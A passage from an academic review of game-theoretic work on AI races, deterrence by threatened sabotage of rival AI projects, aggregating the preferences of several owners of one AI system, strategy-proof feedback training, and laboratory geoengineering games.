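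| Capabilities each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Its own | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Adding teams raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

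### When safety research fails to lower the risk

The example above also shows how safer technology can increase the danger. At e = 0.5, two teams that trust each other stay at full safety. If researchers halve the risk of the fast version from 20 percent to 10 percent, a team gains by cutting safety against a careful rival whenever e exceeds 0.35. Both teams therefore cut safety, and the probability of disaster rises from 0 to 10 percent.

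Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find this effect in a richer model. Two states progress through three levels of knowledge about a technology, which is completely safe at the third level. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. With enmity at 0.3 and one state a level ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold off. Above 20 percent, the leader can hold off as well. Research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent would remove each state's reason to hold off and raise the overall chance of disaster.

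Safety research still helps once the technology is safe enough that everyone deploys it anyway. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner. In this model, reducing enmity never increases the danger, so it is a better policy target than partial improvements in safety.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a narrow lead is dangerous when capabilities are public. In the newer model, a state that is behind can win by deploying first. If enmity is high and its weaker technology has a decent chance of working, it deploys early despite the risk, and it becomes more careful once it catches up. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, it waits, and the race is safer with a gap. Which case describes a real race probably depends on whether a second-best AI system can still win.

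### Racing and holding back in newer models

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let competitors respond to each other during the race. In one, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at its own rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The paper studies equilibria in which firms respond to current positions, and finds only racing when the danger is low, only pacing when it is high, and either one in between. Faster safety progress favours pacing in this model because waiting brings more safety, whereas in the model of Stafford and colleagues, safety improvements made immediate deployment less risky.

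Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and the outcome depends partly on how quickly each firm notices that its rival has stopped. Both firms stop by a definite point if detection is instant, but they can keep each other racing until disaster if it is very slow. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster is certain. Moderately faster detection can make things worse, because a firm that would have stopped first now prefers to wait until it sees its rival stop. The finding that ignorance is safest therefore seems to depend on teams choosing only once. When teams can react, being able to see each other usually makes restraint possible, as in Lehmann's repeated geoengineering game.

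*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they spend on research would extend it to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a published scenario, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of a common rule than of the actual danger. One company slowing down alone achieves much less in the model, because its rivals slow down only partly. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on speed and doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

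There is less evidence from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs, choosing each round between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, and that people more willing to take risks would choose unsafe development more often, but neither prediction held. In later, exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. This is consistent with the idea that fear of losing drives a race, but it needs to be tested in a new experiment. Also, a setback in this game affected only the person who took the risk,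 whereas the models assume a shared disaster.

### Why the parties do not simply agree

In every column of the first table, two careful teams do better than two reckless ones, so both would gain from agreeing to be careful. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when a settlement would harm them less. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's answer to AI systems at least as capable as people.

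Suppose a setting can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and party A wants 0 while party B wants 1. If they fight, the winner imposes its preferred setting and each side also loses 0.1 from the fight itself. If they are equally strong, each expects to lose 0.6 by fighting, which is half the distance between their preferred settings plus the 0.1. Any setting between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than a fight. With two parties, such a range always exists as long as fighting itself causes some loss.

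Private information can keep the two sides from reaching a settlement. Suppose A doesn't know whether B would win a fight 50 or 80 percent of the time. A strong B rejects anything below 0.7, while a weaker B would accept 0.4. If A offers 0.7, it avoids a fight and loses 0.7. If it offers 0.4, it loses 0.4 against the weaker B but 0.9 in a fight with the strong one. The low offer is better for A if it thinks B is more than 40 percent likely to be the weaker type. B could end the uncertainty by proving its strength, but a weak B would rather bluff, and a strong one may have to expose a vulnerability to prove its strength.

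**Inability to commit** can cause fights even when both parties have full information. Suppose the two parties are equal today, but A will finish a decisive AI system in two years. A could promise to keep the setting at 0.5 afterwards, but nobody could enforce that promise, so B should expect a permanent setting of 0. B's expected loss from fighting now is 0.6, which is better than losing 0.5 for two years and 1 from then on. Yet both parties would prefer a lasting setting of 0.5 to a fight.

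**Indivisible stakes** leave no middle setting to agree on. Clifton gives the example of two countries that both claim a holy site. They could draw lots for it, but the losing country would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to. So indivisibility is mostly another commitment problem. A temperature or a release schedule can take intermediate values, but control of the system that chooses it is harder to divide. Joint ownership might be one way to do it.

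Clifton adds that rational parties can miscoordinate. If A has bound itself to accept nothing above 0.45 and B nothing below 0.55, they will fight even though both would prefer a settlement at either limit. Each may have expected the other to be more flexible, or they may disagree about which settlement is fair. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, thinks this is more likely between systems that different developers trained separately, because each system may have learned its own standard for an acceptable deal.

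Very capable AI systems might overcome some of these obstacles. Clifton suggests that they could let a rival inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. But he doubts that these methods will be ready in time. Systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can prove their intentions, and a developer in a close race may not want to spend months making its system more transparent. Better ways to make commitments would not stop parties from making incompatible demands, and could make threats more tempting.

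### Disputes with more than two parties

Adding a third party can leave no settlement that all parties would accept. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, models three states that bargain over one policy setting, with full information and binding agreements. As in the example above, the winner of a war sets the policy for all. In one case, the states are equally strong and prefer settings of 0, 0.5 and 1. With the costs he assigns, the first state would rather attack the second than accept anything above 0.375, and the third would rather attack the first than accept anything below 0.4, so no setting satisfies both.

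The third state's readiness to join the fight can still prevent war, because the first state will then accept anything up to 0.625. In another case, the middle state prefers 0.1 and is three times as strong as either of the others. Under the same threat, the first state will accept only up to 0.36, and war follows. War occurred in about 1 percent of the 6.9 million combinations that Gallop simulated, and generally more often when preferences were further apart. The mechanism requires that two states can settle the policy for a third by fighting each other. This assumption fits control of a single AI system better than control of the climate, which anyone can act on.

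Gallop motivates the model with historical data on military disputes between states. Disputes with exactly two participants became wars with a probability of 0.02, compared with about 0.1 for those with exactly three and 0.15 for all those with more than two. These raw shares do not show that additional parties cause wars. A dispute over something important is more likely both to attract more states and to turn violent, and some states join because a war has already begun.

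### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If a state cannot rely on a rival to keep its promises after winning, it might sabotage the rival to stop it from winning. Sabotage is conflict in the narrow sense because it harms the rival directly, whereas racing does so only indirectly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to disable any project that seemed about to give a rival overwhelming power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible measures that escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres. It notes that stability would require each side to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it.

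Critics doubt that these conditions hold. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts the proposal with nuclear deterrence, where an attack unmistakably crosses a line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds that the proposal doesn't meet established conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer several criticisms. They draw one line at fully autonomous AI research by AI systems, and argue that deterrence can work with vague limits, as it does for cyberattacks on power grids. One critic, David Abecassis, warns that such research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months or years.

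Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise two more difficulties. A state might strike too early on poor intelligence, and the threat of sabotage may not deter, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad intelligence is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They reply to the second point that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

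The second objection remains strong. If failing leaves a state no worse off than abstaining, it should try whenever it has some chance of success, so the threat must make success very unlikely. That requires AI projects to stay exposed, which their owners have strong reason to prevent. Where projects do stay exposed, the threat could give the leading party a reason to accept a joint setting, as the threat of pushing back did in the clash model.

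### Doubts about the race picture

Some researchers think that race models start from the wrong game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier arguments that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would stop if it believed the other would, as the two teams did at e = 0.5. In the paper's own model, two states either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause, and the loss from catastrophe can exceed the value of winning by any amount. Evenly matched states race if they think that loss is small, while both states pause out of self-interest if they think it is large enough. The trust dilemma occurs between these extremes, as does a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the state behind it races.

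Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls, among other evidence, to show a growing fear of catastrophe, but these are an indirect guide to what governments will do. Two other sceptics, Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney, doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, pointing out that the two countries' AI systems are probably only months apart. They and Abecassis also doubt that states have the foresight to act aggressively against a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a large one, and that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt them.

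Public statements fit more than one of these games. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. In January 2026, however, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. By September both publicly supported a slower pace. Companies in a trust dilemma would probably make such statements, but a company that meant to break an agreement would also have reason to make them.

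## Theory of AI systems that act for parties who disagree

Parties that fear losing a race could build one AI system together and share control of it. They would have to agree in advance on what it should do when they want different things, and some of them might lie about what they want. If each party keeps its own system, each system may serve its party faithfully and still work badly with the others. Most of this theory is about AI, but its tools come from welfare economics and the study of voting.

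### One system with two owners

The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. A party's utility is a number for how much it likes an outcome, and under uncertainty the party wants the highest expected utility. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) restates the theorem: if every individual and the planner acting for them behave this way, and the planner respects every unanimous preference, then the planner must maximise a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. An AI system with owners A and B would maximise

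w_A·U_A + w_B·U_B

Critch and Russell (2017) give a geometric argument for this in *Servant of Many Masters*. Each policy the system could follow is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The system can choose randomly between two policies, with any probabilities, which adds every point on the line between them and makes the set of points convex. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on the set's upper right edge. A straight line touches the set at each of these points without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

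The theorem does not determine which weights to use. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a system that serves only one owner is also Pareto-optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to build it.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the owners agree on how likely each outcome is. Critch and Russell give an example in which they don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green, although neither cares about the colour. A robot with equal fixed weights splits the cake, which gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each owner expects 27 based on their own beliefs. No fixed weights can match this, because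 with any fixed weights at least one owner expects 20 or less.

The general result is that a Pareto-optimal system must judge each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs and multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the system then observed. If the weights start at 0.5 each and an event occurs to which A gave probability 0.9 and B gave 0.1, the products are 0.45 and 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. After a second such event, they are about 0.99 and 0.01. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but the weights measure influence, so the owner who predicted better gets more say over what the system tries to achieve. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) is a later conference version of the result.

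Suppose the two river states prefer summer shares of 45 and 75 percent, and each state's loss is the squared distance between the actual share and the one it prefers. They also disagree about how likely some event is, though the event affects neither state's preference. The upstream state gives it a probability of 0.9 and the downstream state 0.1.

| | Setting if the event happens | Setting if it does not | Loss each state expects | Combined loss in fact |
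|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 60 | 60 | 225 | 450 |
| Shifting weights | 48 | 72 | 81 | 738 |

Both states would agree to shifting weights, but their expectations can't both be right. Whatever happens, one state loses 9 and the other loses 729, so their combined loss is greater than at the midpoint.

Economists call this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates it with two groups that both support a two-thirds voting rule because each believes more than two-thirds of the voters are on its side. The paper therefore doesn't treat Pareto-optimality as a compelling standard when beliefs conflict. That seems a fair criticism of the shifting weights, at least when the event is irrelevant to the decision.

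Giving the system one set of beliefs would prevent such bets, but it could also make one owner a dictator. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) cites earlier proofs that, when members' beliefs differ, a group that acts on a single belief and a single utility function can respect every unanimous preference only by making one member a dictator. To avoid both a dictator and a system that settles bets, designers have to let the system override its owners on some matters where they all agree.

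### Why an owner might leave

Once the event has happened, the downstream state faces a setting 27 points from the one it wants, and its weight stays at 0.1 until later events favour its forecasts. If it could leave and force a return to equal weights, its loss would fall from 729 to 225. Critch and Russell say that their approach could make negotiations more successful if the owners still uphold the contract after its bets are settled. The theorem does not cover what the owners might do once the system is running. An upstream state that expects its neighbour to leave after losing has no reason to accept the bet, and the same inability to commit can lead rational parties to fight.

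Critch and Russell nevertheless see joint ownership as a way to weaken the motive to race. If two nations can't agree on what a shared system should do, each may prefer to race to build its own, so more attractive terms should make them more willing to share.

In the river example, better terms could matter when both states are overconfident about winning a race. Suppose the winner imposes its preferred setting, leaving the loser 30 points from its own. If each state thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning, each has an expected loss of 450 from racing, even without counting accidents, compared with 225 under equal weights. But if each thinks it has an 80 percent chance, each expects to lose only 180 by racing and would demand a fixed weight of at least 0.55. Those demands add up to more than 1, so no fixed weights can satisfy both. Shifting weights would satisfy both, with an expected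 loss of 81 for each.

The argument is strongest when the parties disagree sharply about the future, but that is also when the eventual loser has the most to gain from leaving. A state that left would probably start building its own system, and the race would begin after all. The arrangement needs a way to stop owners from withdrawing, and the theorem does not provide one.

Critch lists other unsolved problems. To get a larger starting weight, an owner may exaggerate how well it would do alone. It may also misreport its beliefs or what it wants. If one owner has private information, the other might accept a smaller weight in exchange for it, but there is no established procedure for such a trade.

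### Exaggerated reports

Three parties share a system that chooses a setting between 0 and 10, and they want 2, 5 and 6. If the system takes the mean of honest reports, it chooses 4.3. The first party can lower this to 3.7 by reporting 0.

The other parties can exaggerate too, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) reviews what happens when they all do. In equilibrium, a party that finds the result too high reports the minimum, and a party that finds it too low reports the maximum. Only a party that is getting exactly what it wants reports anything in between. Here the reports become 0, 5 and 10, and the mean is 5. If the parties wanted 1, 2 and 9, they would report 0, 0 and 10, and the result would be 3.3 instead of the honest mean of 4. The result therefore depends partly on where the scale ends.

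Using the median, or middle report, removes the reason to exaggerate. If three parties prefer 2, 5 and 6 and report truthfully, the setting is 5. The party that prefers 2 can change it only by reporting more than 5, and the party that prefers 6 only by reporting less than 5, so either would move the setting further from its own preference. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no party can ever gain by misreporting. The median is strategy-proof when preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that each party likes a setting less the further it is from the party's best level on either side.

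The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem makes some restriction of this kind unavoidable. If there are at least three possible outcomes and parties may rank them in any order, any rule that can produce every outcome either always follows the same party or sometimes lets a party gain by misreporting its preferences.

The median does not depend on how far the outer parties are from the result. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the mean of honest reports gives a combined loss of 8.7 and the median gives 10. The mean also gives 10 when only the first party exaggerates, so in this example one false report removes the mean's advantage.

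When there are only two parties, there is no middle report. Novikov cites a theorem by Hervé Moulin that solves this by adding fixed numbers to the reports, with one fewer fixed number than there are parties. If the two river states report 45 and 75 and the fixed number is 60, the system takes the median of the three, which is 60. Neither state can get a setting it prefers to 60 by misreporting. If both wanted more than 60, the setting would be the lower of their two preferences. The states would have to agree on the fixed number beforehand.

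### Settings with several dimensions

Many AI systems combine preferences about several things at once. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers later proposed describing each person's preferences as a list of numbers, one for each feature of an outcome, and averaging the lists. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies this method for two groups, each made up of people with identical preferences.

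Such a list can be treated as an arrow, and only its direction affects which outcome the car prefers. The angle between two groups' arrows determines how often they disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree in half of all cases, and at 180 degrees in all of them. Feffer and colleagues find that a minority wins less than its share of the disputes even when everyone is honest, and that it does worse as disagreement grows. By their formulas, a minority of 30 percent wins about 26 percent of disputes at 90 degrees and about 13 percent at 150 degrees.

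When the groups report strategically, the majority can always choose a report that turns the average into its own true preference. If there is a stable pair of reports, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which neither group randomises, the majority wins every dispute. Such a pair exists only if the angle between the groups' true preferences is less than

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

where α is the minority's share of the population. Stable reporting fails when the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size. With a minority of 45 percent, it fails once the groups disagree in about 70 percent of cases. With a minority of 10 percent, it fails only above about 96 percent.

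This happens because nearly opposed arrows are about equally far apart in both directions around the circle. The majority shifts its report one way to cancel the minority's pull, the minority then gains by pulling from the other side, and the majority has to change its report again. In a system that updates as reports come in, the settings could keep changing indefinitely, although Feffer and colleagues did not model the process over time.

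In their model, taking the median of each number separately removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone reports truthfully. Following the preferences of one person drawn at random also removes any reason to lie, and it gives the minority its proportional share. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also uses this "random dictatorship" as its main example of a strategy-proof rule. The rule works badly for a shared outcome. In the river example, drawing lots between 45 and 75 percent gives each state an expected loss of 450, twice the loss at the midpoint.

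Novikov reports that medians taken one dimension at a time can fall outside a limited budget. For example, suppose three parties are dividing 10 units of water among winter power, irrigation and storage. The first wants 5, 5 and 0, the second 5, 0 and 5, and the third 0, 5 and 5. The median for each use is 5, so the total is 15 units, 5 more than are available.

The medians can also be wasteful. If three parties each want all 10 units for a different use, the median for every use is 0 and nobody gets anything. All three would be closer to what they want with 3.3 units for each use. The median is both strategy-proof and Pareto-optimal when there is one dimension, but designers may have to give up one of these properties when there are several.

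The same difficulty arises in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method of training a model on people's comparisons of possible outputs. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The rater gains undue influence by overstating a preference about a feature that none of the raters cares about. They also prove that any fully strategy-proof method with k raters can do k times worse than the best possible policy.

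Their remedy takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences and, to allow for errors in the estimates, assumes the least favourable values that fit the data. Raters then gain only slightly by lying, and the model approaches the best policy as the number of raters and the amount of data increase. The guarantee requires that the features the model can produce vary independently within fixed limits. The river's water budget does not meet that condition, because more water for one use leaves less for the others.

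### One system for each party

If each party has its own AI system, nobody has to combine preferences in advance. The systems have to deal with each other instead. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model this as a game in which every principal hands all its choices to one agent. They separate *control*, which is how well an agent serves its own principal, from *cooperation*, which is how well the agents do together. Each can fail because of what the agents want or because of what they are able to do, which gives four measures on a scale from 0 to 1:

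| | What the agents want | What the agents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How close an agent comes to its best reply to the others |
| Cooperation | How closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the group | How far the agents improve on the worst equilibrium |

In one example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn, worth 6, or a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers its value to each car by 3 on the autobahn and by 2 on the beach road. Each car's goals are assumed to match its passenger's exactly.

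| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beach |
|---|---|---|
| First car: autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car: beach | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If one took the beach road instead, they would average 4. A passenger whose car always took the beach road would be worse off, but both passengers would gain if the cars tossed a coin for the autobahn or took turns. Each car serves its passenger faithfully and makes no mistakes, but the two have no way to make and keep such a deal.

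Sourbut and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium of a game between perfectly controlled agents can waste almost all the welfare at stake, even when the agents' preferences are nearly identical by the paper's measure. Conflict over a shared setting belongs to the same family of games, and handing the decisions to perfectly faithful agents would not reduce the waste.

Two parties that want different levels of a shared outcome can't both have their best result, however skilled their agents are or however well those agents cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues show that the gap between what everyone would ideally get and what is achievable shrinks as the parties' preferences become more alike. They also show that perfectly faithful agents that cooperate perfectly will reach a Pareto-optimal result, but not necessarily the one with the highest total welfare for the principals. This is because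 the agents may give the principals different relative weights from those in that total, so even perfect cooperation leaves open how to weight each principal's welfare.

To test the theory, they generated random games with about ten possible outcomes each and varied one of the four measures at a time, holding the other three at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. The agents' goals mattered more than their capabilities in these small games, where coordination is easy. The games were not modelled on real disputes, so the results do not show which measure matters most in a real dispute.

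In practice, observers would have to estimate the measures from the agents' behaviour. Sourbut and colleagues find that estimating what agents want is much easier than estimating what they can do, because judging ability requires knowing how well they could have done otherwise. Observers would also need to see the agents act both alone and together. A government could have years of good experience with its own scheduler and still know little about how it would act alongside a neighbour's.

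### Several principals paying one agent

A third arrangement, which economists call "common agency", leaves one agent in charge, but the parties compete for its services instead of owning it jointly. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) describes a version in which the parties, called principals, offer terms to the agent simultaneously and independently. The agent has private information and responds in whatever way suits it best. The main analysis covers principals who care only about their own dealings with the agent, so a shared setting needs the paper's extension to principals who also care about what the others obtain.

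Novikov reviews a separate line of work, mostly by Russian researchers, in which several principals contribute to one agent's pay. The researchers find that principals with fairly close interests jointly cover the agent's costs, and each does at least as well as it would as the agent's only principal. When their interests are nearly opposite, the principals bid against each other, and one wins and overpays.

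Suppose an operator can run a shared system at A's preferred setting, at B's, or at one in the middle, and each option costs 2. A's preferred setting is worth 10 to A, B's is worth 7 to B, and neither party gets anything from the other's. A would make a profit of 8 if it had the operator to itself, and B would make 5 if B had the operator instead.

| Value of the middle setting | Chosen setting | Payment to the operator | A's profit | B's profit | Operator's profit |
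|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to A, 6.5 to B | Middle | 1 from each | 8 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 4 to A, 3 to B | A's | Just over 7 from A | About 3 | 0 | About 5 |

Novikov gives Karavaev's exact condition for the cooperative regime. At the joint choice, each principal's income must be at least the profit it could make alone with the agent, and the principals' total profit must be at least the sum of those individual profits. In the first row the total is 13.5 and the sum is 13, so cooperation works. In the second row a compromise is worth too little, so A has to outbid B. If the two principals are equally strong in the competitive regime, the agent gets all the profit.

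The agents in these models want to be paid. An AI system may have no use for money, but the company that runs it does and may control what the system recommends. In the example, the operator earns nothing when its clients nearly agree and about 5 when they are far apart. A company serving two rival governments would therefore have a financial reason to keep them from finding a compromise.

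## Laboratory games in which people disagree about a common level

In the models so far, each party works out its best choice and then makes it. Economists have tested whether people do this by paying students to play the free-driver's game. No AI system took part in these experiments, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

### Wanting 2, 6 or 10

For *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues put 144 students at the University of Bologna into teams of two. They randomly gave each team a preferred level of 2, 6 or 10, which it kept throughout. In every round, each team had 150 tokens and could produce 0 to 15 units at 4 tokens each. The common level was the sum of all teams' production, and a team lost 10 tokens for each unit the common level was above or below its preferred level. Economists call this a public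 "good or bad" game, because the same unit can help one player and harm another. The instructions never mentioned the climate. Teammates could chat and had to agree on a choice, but teams could not talk to each other.

The teams played ten rounds in pairs and then fifteen in groups of six, with two teams preferring each of three levels. A team that wants 10 gains 10 tokens from every unit until the level reaches 10, and pays only 4. In equilibrium, the two teams that want 10 therefore produce 10 units between them and the other four produce nothing. The efficient level, which gives the group its highest total earnings, is 6.

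In the groups of six, the average level was 9.8. The teams that wanted 10 did 86 percent of the production and split it exactly in 37 percent of cases. Groups earned 82 percent of the maximum, slightly below the predicted 87 percent. The teams that wanted 10 earned about 65 percent more than those that wanted 2.

These percentages understate the effect of free-driving because they include the 150 tokens that every team receives whatever it produces. A group that produced nothing would still earn 75 percent of the maximum. The groups therefore gained only about a quarter of what the best common level could have added.

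### When players can push back

In half of the sessions, teams could also choose negative numbers, down to −15, at the same price per unit. Unlike in the clash model, every unit costs the same, so in equilibrium teams that want 10 choose 15 each, teams that want 2 choose −15 each, and teams in the middle bring the total to 6, the efficient level. The group spends 264 tokens to reach it, when 24 would have been enough.

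The average level was 5.97, almost exactly as predicted, but groups earned only 34 percent of the maximum, about half the predicted 67 percent. The predictions assume that teams with the same preferred level split their effort equally. The table shows earnings per team per round in groups of six.

| Preferred level | Nobody acts | No push-back, predicted | No push-back, observed | Push-back, predicted | Push-back, observed |
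|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 33 |
| 6 | 90 | 110 | 109 | 138 | 67 |
| 10 | 50 | 130 | 115 | 50 | 23 |

Teams that wanted 2 earned less than half as much once they could defend themselves, which agrees with the clash model when action costs little. The model also predicted that teams that wanted 6 would gain, but they lost. Earnings were more unequal than predicted, with a Gini index of 0.31 instead of 0.25 (0 would mean equal earnings). On average, every type of team did worse than if nobody had acted, but the game gave them no way to agree on a moratorium.

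The extra loss came from the level repeatedly missing 6, not from fiercer fighting. These misses took away 44 percent of the maximum. Wasted effort took another 22 percent, less than the predicted third. The level was at or below 0 in about 23 percent of cases, at or above 15 in about 16 percent, and exactly 6 in only 4.4 percent. Such swings increase the loss even if they average out. At a steady level of 6, the six teams together lose 160 tokens a round from missing their preferred levels. If the level alternates between 0 and 12, the average is still 6 but they lose 360.

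Abatayo and colleagues think that restraint caused the swings. Teams at both extremes pushed less hard than the equilibrium requires, perhaps to avoid an escalation, and the others could not tell how much less. With push-back, every team has to guess what others will do, whereas without it only the teams that want 10 have to guess, because the rest do best by producing nothing. This explanation fits the results from pairs, where misses cost only 8 percent of the maximum, and it fits the decline in misses with experience. Some of the noise, though, probably came from unresolved disagreements between teammates, which affected 16 percent of cases with push-back and 3 percent of those without.

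### Richer and poorer players

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, ran the game with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. They kept the prices and the preferred levels of 2, 6 and 10, but each player acted alone in a group of three. They reshuffled groups and roles every round, so nobody could build a reputation or learn another player's habits.

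The average level was 10.01 when all players had equal endowments and could not push back. Individuals strayed further from the equilibrium than in Bologna. The free-driver, who wanted 10, produced 6.4 units. The player who wanted 6 produced 2.4 and the one who wanted 2 produced 1.2, although both should have produced nothing, so they helped to pay for a level that was too high for them. Given what they produced, 6.4 was the free-driver's best choice. The group result therefore seems robust to the other players' mistakes, as long as the free-driver makes up the difference. The mistakes still reduced earnings to less than 80 percent of the maximum, when theory predicts 87 to 95 percent, probably because a free-driver among strangers could not know how much the others would add.

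Abatayo and colleagues had suggested that unequal wealth might make free-driving worse, but when Cherry and colleagues gave the three players 100, 150 and 200 tokens, the level fell slightly, to 9.15. Each player could produce up to a tenth of their endowment, so even the poorest could raise the level to 10 alone. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a party badly wants a high level but can't afford it.

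In another treatment, the highest single contribution set the level, much as the strictest of several content filters determines what gets through. The level was 9.48, and the free-driver produced 9.1 units, which was closer to the theory's prediction. The group also paid for about 6 units a round that had no effect.

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) used the same rule with 120 students in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*. Everyone could first pay to reduce the need for action, and some players could then change the common level for free. The chosen level was about 25 percent above the efficient one, and the player who wanted the highest level, the free-driver, was responsible for it in 80.5 percent of cases. Players who knew that free action would follow invested about 41 tokens in the first stage, compared with 33 for the others. They may have been trying to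 give the free-driver less reason to act.

The Wyoming students who could push back followed the same pattern as the players in Bologna. With equal endowments, the average level was 6.06, and players used about 19 units of effort in total, compared with the 36 that theory predicts. They still earned only 25 to 50 percent of the maximum, below the predicted 59 to 68 percent. Unequal endowments left the average level about the same but raised total effort to 24 units.

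Doubling everyone's endowment from 100 to 200 tokens raised the largest possible push from 10 to 20. The average level rose from 3.6 to 7.8, although in theory both sides should have pushed harder and the level should have stayed at 6. Players who wanted 10 increased their push from 6.1 to 9.5, while those who wanted 2 hardly changed theirs. The level also varied more between groups, with the standard deviation rising from 6.7 to 10.7. If AI increases what every party can do, the party that wants the highest level might gain a similar advantage, but this is speculative because the larger push by players who wanted 10 was only borderline significant.

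### Paying the free-driver to do less

In the basic game, those who want less could pay the free-driver to hold back. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, tested such side-payments with 264 students in Bologna, in a game without push-back. The 72 who played without payments were the same students as in the 2020 study, so their results are not independent confirmation of free-driving.

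Suppose one team wants a level of 2 and another wants 10. If the level falls from 10 to 2, the first team gains 80 tokens. The second loses 80 but saves 32 on production, so both are better off if the first pays the second between 48 and 80. With six teams, lowering the level from 10 to 6 leaves the two free-drivers 64 tokens worse off in total, while each of the other four teams gains 40. One team can't profitably pay 64 by itself, but two can share the payment, and each of the four would prefer that two others did.

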